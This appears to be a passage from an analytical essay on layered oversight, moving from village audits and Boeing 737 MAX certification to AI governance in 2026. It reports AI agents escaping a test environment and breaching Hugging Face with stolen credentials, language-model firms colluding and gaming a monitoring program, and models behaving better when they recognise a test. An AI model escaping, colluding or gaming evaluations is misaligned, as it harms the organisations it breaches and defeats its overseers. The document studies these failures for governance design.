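Almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages that were certain to have an audit. Auditors mostly found procedural faults, not evidence that could convict anyone of theft, and prosecutions were rare, so a serious penalty was much less likely than an audit. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, which suggests they replaced one form of corruption with another.

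The invitations increased attendance by about 40%, but neither they nor the comment forms had a clear effect on total missing spending. Invitations did reduce missing wages, perhaps because workers have a personal reason to check what they are paid. They had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost and which each villager could leave others to check. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out. When the village government did so, local elites could pass the forms to their supporters, which gave the government some influence over who commented on its own project, much like a plant that chooses its own auditor.

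The two kinds of monitoring may interact in a way that these averages don't show. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in a draft paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that greater participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but the effect disappeared in villages with one. They suggest that people put less effort into monitoring a project when they expect a credible auditor to do it.

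Adding an audit could even make oversight worse. Suppose it costs a villager 1 to challenge the officials, and the challenge prevents a theft that would cost that villager 2. Without an audit, the villager speaks up and the theft is prevented. If an audit would already prevent 60% of the theft, a challenge would save the villager only another 0.8, so the villager stays quiet and 40% of the theft goes ahead. The monitor on a Nepali canal faced a similar calculation, since the job was worth doing with three farmers but not with two.

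The reanalysis compares groups of only about 100 villages each and tests for a pattern that Olken's paper didn't emphasise, so the result needs confirmation elsewhere. Still, neither the Java nor the Gujarat evidence suggests that two layers together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification involves a longer chain of reliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing pays the employees who do this for its aircraft, much as Gujarat's plants paid their auditors. Airlines, pilots and many foreign regulators then rely on the FAA's approval.

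Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had equipped the aircraft with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and made it more powerful. Two parts of the FAA needed to know about these changes. One judged whether the design was safe, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided what training pilots needed.

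In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group. They discovered in 2016 that MCAS also worked at low speeds, but didn't tell the group. Believing that MCAS operated only in rare manoeuvres, the group left it out of its report on training, and the manuals and training materials for US airlines left it out too. (A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.)

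Other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials responsible for airworthiness about the extension, but the information did not reach the FAA office that needed it to decide on training. A model that treated the FAA as a single player would miss this failure, because it would treat both offices as having the same information.

The two approvals also depended on each other. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and counter it within seconds, but the training decision left many pilots unaware that the system existed. In contract terms, one component relied on an assumption that no other component guaranteed. If Boeing had listed the pilots' reaction as an assumption in the analysis and named the office responsible for it, somebody might have noticed the gap.

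The first 737 MAX crash revealed the danger, but the response was too weak. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a software change. Regulators around the world grounded the plane only after the second crash, less than five months later.

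## Labs, evaluators, regulators and users in AI oversight

AI oversight in late 2026 has most of the levels found in aircraft certification, but fewer legal powers connect them. Labs review their own models, outside evaluators examine some of those models, and governments run testing institutes. A few new laws require labs to report to regulators, and courts can review what regulators do. Users decide which products to use.

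### Who reports to whom

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is an example of review inside a lab. In its April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI has since changed its rules and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, now considers the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

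The EU's AI Act adds several levels above the lab. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, writes that providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can fine a provider, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Mehta notes that tools a lab builds only for its own use remain largely outside the rules.

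California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, a risk that the EU rules mostly don't cover. The act doesn't require an outside audit.

At the US federal level, Mehta suggests two bodies that could collect safety reports: the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and CAISI, a testing centre at the national standards institute. Neither has the power to demand incident reports or enforce safety rules.

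| Level | What it can do | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Review inside a lab | Recommend safeguards | Management and a board committee |
| Outside evaluator | Test and publish, within the access it gets | Mainly its clients and readers |
| CAISI | Test models and help write standards | The Commerce Department |
| EU AI Office | Demand information and prepare fines | The Commission and the Court of Justice |
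| California's attorney general | Sue for penalties | State courts and voters |

A lab that answers to both California and the EU has several principals, which creates the coordination problems of common agency. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both sets of rules in one document. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight.

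*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and notes that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies accountable. But a regulator that enforces a lab's framework is enforcing guarantees that the lab chose and can later weaken. Mehta points out that Anthropic's earlier policies committed the company to pause in some circumstances, and that a 2026 rewrite replaced those commitments with roadmaps and risk reports.

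### What an outside evaluator can learn

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

In October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

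Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

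These accounts don't settle whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A lab needs rules about what staff may tell outsiders, since details of a break-in could help the next attacker. But an evaluator gets much of what it knows from the lab's staff, whom the lab can dismiss. Staff who can't tell which conversations are safe may share less with evaluators, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

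If audits then find too few violations, the lab guarantee fails, as it did in the earlier variation with a detection rate of 32%. Reviewing the auditor's working papers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the auditor has done every check and reported honestly.

Legal protection for this channel is incomplete. California's act protects certain safety staff who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the relevant authority, but it doesn't list private evaluators as recipients. A regulator could make the channel less dependent on the lab by requiring it to let named staff speak to an approved evaluator, with agreed rules for sensitive material.

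OpenAI was strengthening its internal reviews during the same period. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs be required to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

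OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. These reviews are guards in Zhu's sense, and their value depends on honest evidence. All three stages draw on evidence from the same company's staff, so if the staff hold something back, every review may miss it. Outside evaluators would help most if they had a source of information outside the lab's control.

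### Discerning users

Users can also discipline a regulator. Evolutionary game theory suits them better than ordinary equilibrium analysis, because it assumes only that people tend to copy whatever has recently worked well. In a small hypothetical model, users, developers and regulators all adapt in this way. The payoffs, for each potential user, are:

| Player | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| User | 4 from a safe product, −4 from an unsafe one, 0 from none |
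| Developer | 6 if the user adopts; safety costs 4; an unsafe product brings an expected fine of 5 if the regulator works |
| Regulator | A fee of 2 if the user adopts; working costs 1 |

If users adopt every product, a regulator gets its fee whether or not it does its job, so it does nothing and saves the 1 it would have spent. Developers earn 6 by cutting corners and 2 by being safe, so they cut corners. Users lose 4 each and eventually stop using the products, and the market collapses.

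Now suppose some users are discerning, meaning they adopt a product only if its regulator has a record of working. Let d be their share, and let the rest adopt everything. A regulator that works gets 2 − 1 = 1, while one that doesn't gets 2(1 − d). Working pays if d is above one half. Developers under a working regulator then get 2 by being safe and 1 by cutting corners, so they are safe. The general condition is

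share of discerning users × regulator's fee > cost of working.

But checking a regulator's record takes effort. If all regulators do their work, users who skip the check get the same safe product with less effort, so other users copy them and the share of discerning users falls. When it reaches one half, some regulators start to neglect their work. Suppose checking lowers a user's payoff by 0.2 but prevents a loss of 4 when the regulator is neglectful. Users then break even on checking when 5% of regulators are neglectful, since 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The populations either settle at these shares or circle around them.

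Raising the fine on developers doesn't change the 5%, because neglectful regulators never impose the fine. Halving the cost of a check would halve the neglect. News outlets could lower that cost by publishing regulators' records, but they would need their own reason to investigate carefully.

This result applies to the joined system, because all three levels respond to one another. It also assumes that an unsafe product harms its own users, which is not true of the worst AI risks. If a model is useful to its users but helps someone else build a weapon, users lose nothing by adopting it and have no reason to look at the regulator's record.

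### How a weak rule can lower safety

A safety rule can backfire even if everyone obeys it. Suppose one company makes a general-purpose model and another builds an application on it. Each pays 1 per unit of safety work it does, and the product's safety is the total number of units from both. Each unit, up to a total of 6, brings the model maker 2 in extra sales and the application company 0.5. The application company also earns 5 from being in the market.

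Without regulation, the application company does no safety work, because each unit of it costs 1 and brings in only 0.5. The model maker gains 1 on each unit and does all 6 units. A regulator then requires every application to have a safety level of at least 4. The product already exceeds that level, so the requirement looks harmless.

But the model maker moves first and can now stop its own safety work. The application company then has to add 4 units or leave the market, and adding them is still profitable. The model maker earns 2 × 4 = 8 at no cost, compared with 6 before.

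| Rule | Model maker's safety work | Application company's | Total safety | Profits (maker, application) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6, 8 |
| Application must reach 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8, 3 |
| Model and application must each reach 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6, 8 |

Without the rule, a model maker that cut its safety work would have had an unsafe product that sold badly. The rule makes someone else repair the product, so cutting safety work becomes profitable. In this example, any minimum between 3 and 6 that applies only to the application lowers safety. A minimum below 3 changes nothing, because the repaired product would earn the model maker too little to justify the cut.

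Applying the same minimum to the model itself restores the original outcome. The model maker can no longer leave the work to others, and once it has to do 4 units it prefers to do all 6. The example shows that a rule can backfire, but it doesn't show that this is common. The regulator's guarantee, a safety level of at least 4, holds throughout, so checking compliance at the application company would never reveal that the rule had made the product less safe.

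### Enforced rules in a market of AI agents

AI agents let researchers test institutions repeatedly under controlled conditions. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two firms that sold the same two goods in a Cournot market. In each round, each firm chose how much of each good to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. Firms in such a market can collude without exchanging messages if each takes over one good and leaves the other to its rival.

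The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, each model's instructions banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored output and market shares and gave suspected firms warnings, then fines, then suspensions. The fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and firms could earn back good standing. The rules were public, and the program could impose only the penalties they listed.

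The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone or in mixed pairs, which gave six combinations. Each combination played 15 times under each regime. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by comparing each market with its competitive equilibrium:

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
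| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the average grade in all six combinations. The written ban had little effect overall, and with GPT-5 Mini alone the grade was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the penalties around the same condition as the lab guarantee, that the probability of a sanction times its cost should be at least the extra profit from collusion. But their firms were far from fully deterred. If they had been, the program would never have had to carry out its threat, but it issued 427 fines and 303 warnings and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

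The researchers measured success by market concentration and firm specialisation, the same kinds of statistics that the program monitored. Firms could score better by learning what the program looked for, and the researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. Profits also fell, but partly because of the fines.

The experiment tests two levels together but proves no theorem about them. Its overseer is a program that has no payoffs and takes no bribes, much like the honest regulator in the running example. The researchers leave layered roles and the separation of powers to future work. In a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can pass individual tests and still collude when they interact, so audits of single agents can't detect the problem. The experiment supports this, although its small market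 is much simpler than the settings they have in mind.

### Separating what each checker can see

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) gave the checking roles to AI agents too. A Composer drafts a document from source material. A Corroborator, which can read the sources, checks the draft for unsupported claims. A Critic then scores the draft out of 100 without seeing the sources, and drafts below about 85 go back for revision.

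The Critic has no function that retrieves the sources, so it can't read them, whatever it is told or decides to do. Human institutions usually have to trust a reviewer to respect such a boundary.

Of 474 small writing projects, 327 finished successfully, 86 failed, and users abandoned most of the rest. The Corroborator flagged 381 of 733 documents (52%) as containing at least one unsupported claim. Among the 98 projects with complete scores, the average score rose by about 25 points between the first and last drafts. A successful project cost $0.29 on average.

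In one project, the Composer had to write a literature review from a search transcript that contained little more than titles and snippets. The Corroborator rejected the first two drafts because they invented content. The third listed only what the transcript contained, and the Critic gave it 28 because a list did not fulfil the task. In the fourth, the Composer refused to invent the missing content and proposed four alternatives, which scored 85.

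The nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents, which Waites argues is a sign of real quality control, doesn't support that conclusion because a Corroborator that tossed a coin would produce the same split. Testing the Corroborator's accuracy would require people to check a sample of its verdicts. The study also had no comparison group, so the scores might have risen just as much with one reviewer who could see everything.

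All the agents came from one model family, Claude 4.5. Giving them different information may lead them to notice different errors, but it doesn't remove a mistaken belief they all share. Waites says the results are consistent with the idea that structure can make unreliable parts reliable, and calls for controlled experiments. The work shows that such a system is cheap to run, but doesn't prove any guarantee about its parts or the whole.

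### Requirements that work only one at a time

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study which requirements a regulator can enforce if it sees only test results. In the model, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence, which sets how much it may earn after each possible test result. The regulator wants providers that meet the requirement to expect a profit and all others to expect none, so that the others choose to stay out.

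Suppose a lab pays a fee of 14 for a licence that pays it 20 if its model responds safely to a randomly chosen biology question. If the model responds safely to a share p of such questions, the lab's expected payment is 20p, so buying the licence is profitable only if p is above 70%. The licence therefore enforces a 70% requirement, even though the response to one question could never show whether a particular model meets it.

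Suppose the regulator also requires more than 70% on questions about hacking. Model A is safe on 100% of hacking questions and 60% of biology questions, and model B has the reverse scores. Both fail, but a provider that picks A or B at random for each question scores 80% on both subjects and passes.

No set of licences can treat A, B and the mixture correctly. The mixture's expected profit from any licence is the average of A's and B's, so if no licence is profitable for either of them, none is profitable for the mixture. The regulator must therefore either admit a provider that fails or exclude one that passes.

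Singh and colleagues prove that a requirement is enforceable in this sense if and only if the set of failing test-result distributions is closed and convex. Closed means roughly that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that mixing two failing distributions never produces a passing one. The biology and hacking requirements each meet this condition, but a requirement to satisfy both doesn't.

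Giving each subject to a separate regulator doesn't help if a provider needs both licences. With the same fee and payment for each, model A's provider gains 20 − 14 = 6 on hacking and loses 14 − 12 = 2 on biology. The provider gains 4 overall, so it enters, although the model fails the biology requirement.

A cautious regulator can treat all mixtures of failing models as failing, which excludes every bad provider but also some good ones. It can also replace the two requirements with an average, which it can enforce. But model A would then pass with an average of 80%, despite its weakness in biology.

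The researchers tested their scheme on an image classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by looking at the background. The fee was 15, and a licence could pay at most 250. The licence of a model trained to rely less on backgrounds grew to the maximum, while an ordinary model never earned back its fee.

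The theorem covers one regulator and one provider at a time, and its composition result is about combining requirements, not levels of oversight. It assumes that the regulator is honest and that each provider knows how its model will perform and what that performance is worth. A model that behaved better when it recognised a test would also undermine the scheme, because the evidence would no longer describe its behaviour in use.

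Evaluators must also decide where to look. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) recommends Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a random inspection plan and an attacker studies it before choosing a target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service and Coast Guard have used such plans.

Suppose an evaluator can test only one of two areas. An attacker gains 4 from an untested flaw in coding, 8 from one in medicine and nothing from a flaw in a tested area. Testing medicine two-thirds of the time limits the attacker's expected gain to about 2.7 in either area, while an even split would allow 4 in medicine. The calculation assumes that the evaluator follows its plan, but an evaluator with its own incentives may not. Kim and colleagues propose research directions and do not prove any results about combining levels of oversight.

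### Early warning across labs

The levels described so far mostly cover one lab at a time. Mehta proposes adding something like the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, under which regulators watch for risks building up across many institutions. The proposal covers AI that labs use internally and would begin as a voluntary pilot.

In the first layer, labs, evaluators and independent researchers send reports in a standard format to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes each one to a working group on cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage, which has a response plan ready. The second layer sets the strength of each lab's safeguards according to three measures:

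- effective compute at risk, which multiplies a model's training compute by scores from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and its reach
- red-team hours, weighted by the testers' independence and access
- the consistency of the model's safe behaviour under pressure.

Access makes a large difference to the second measure. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to a model's internals counts as 1 and an hour with only ordinary outside access counts as 0.2. If the lab's own testers get an independence weight of 0.5, 1,000 hours of their work with full access count as 500, while 1,000 hours by a fully independent evaluator with ordinary access count as 200. The lab could raise the evaluator's total to 1,000 by giving it full access, which is a useful incentive to open up the model. But because the weighted hours are added together, the lab could also reach any target using only its own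 staff.

The coordinator would look for connections that no single lab can see, such as the same attack working on models from two labs within a short period. This is the most valuable part of the proposal, because separate error rates do not reveal shared weaknesses. Mehta lists several places to look, including shared training data, cloud providers and evaluation suites.

The first measure is less suited to the purpose because it scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system seen so far. A leading model scores 1 this year, and its much more autonomous successor also scores 1 next year. If all the labs advance together, the score won't show it. Adding an absolute scale would avoid this.

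Mehta also considers who would check the coordinator, which could misuse the reports for surveillance or to punish labs that fell out of political favour. Mehta suggests protections including an oversight board, court appeals and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. The paper contains no theorem or experiment about whether the two layers would work together. It describes planned exercises to measure, for instance, how quickly the system sorts and acts on a report.

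Reports from different labs are also hard to combine if each lab records different things. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that teams building AI agents each invent their own incompatible audit records, policy language and escalation procedures. They want shared specifications that a machine can check, so that one written rule controls what an agent may do, how evaluators test it and when a human must step in. They are developing a prototype for agents that process data.

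Shared specifications could expose gaps like the one in the 737 MAX's certification, where one office relied on something that no other office had promised. Kumar and Jha examine whether rules and records fit together technically, but labs would still need a reason to keep honest records, and auditors a reason to read them.
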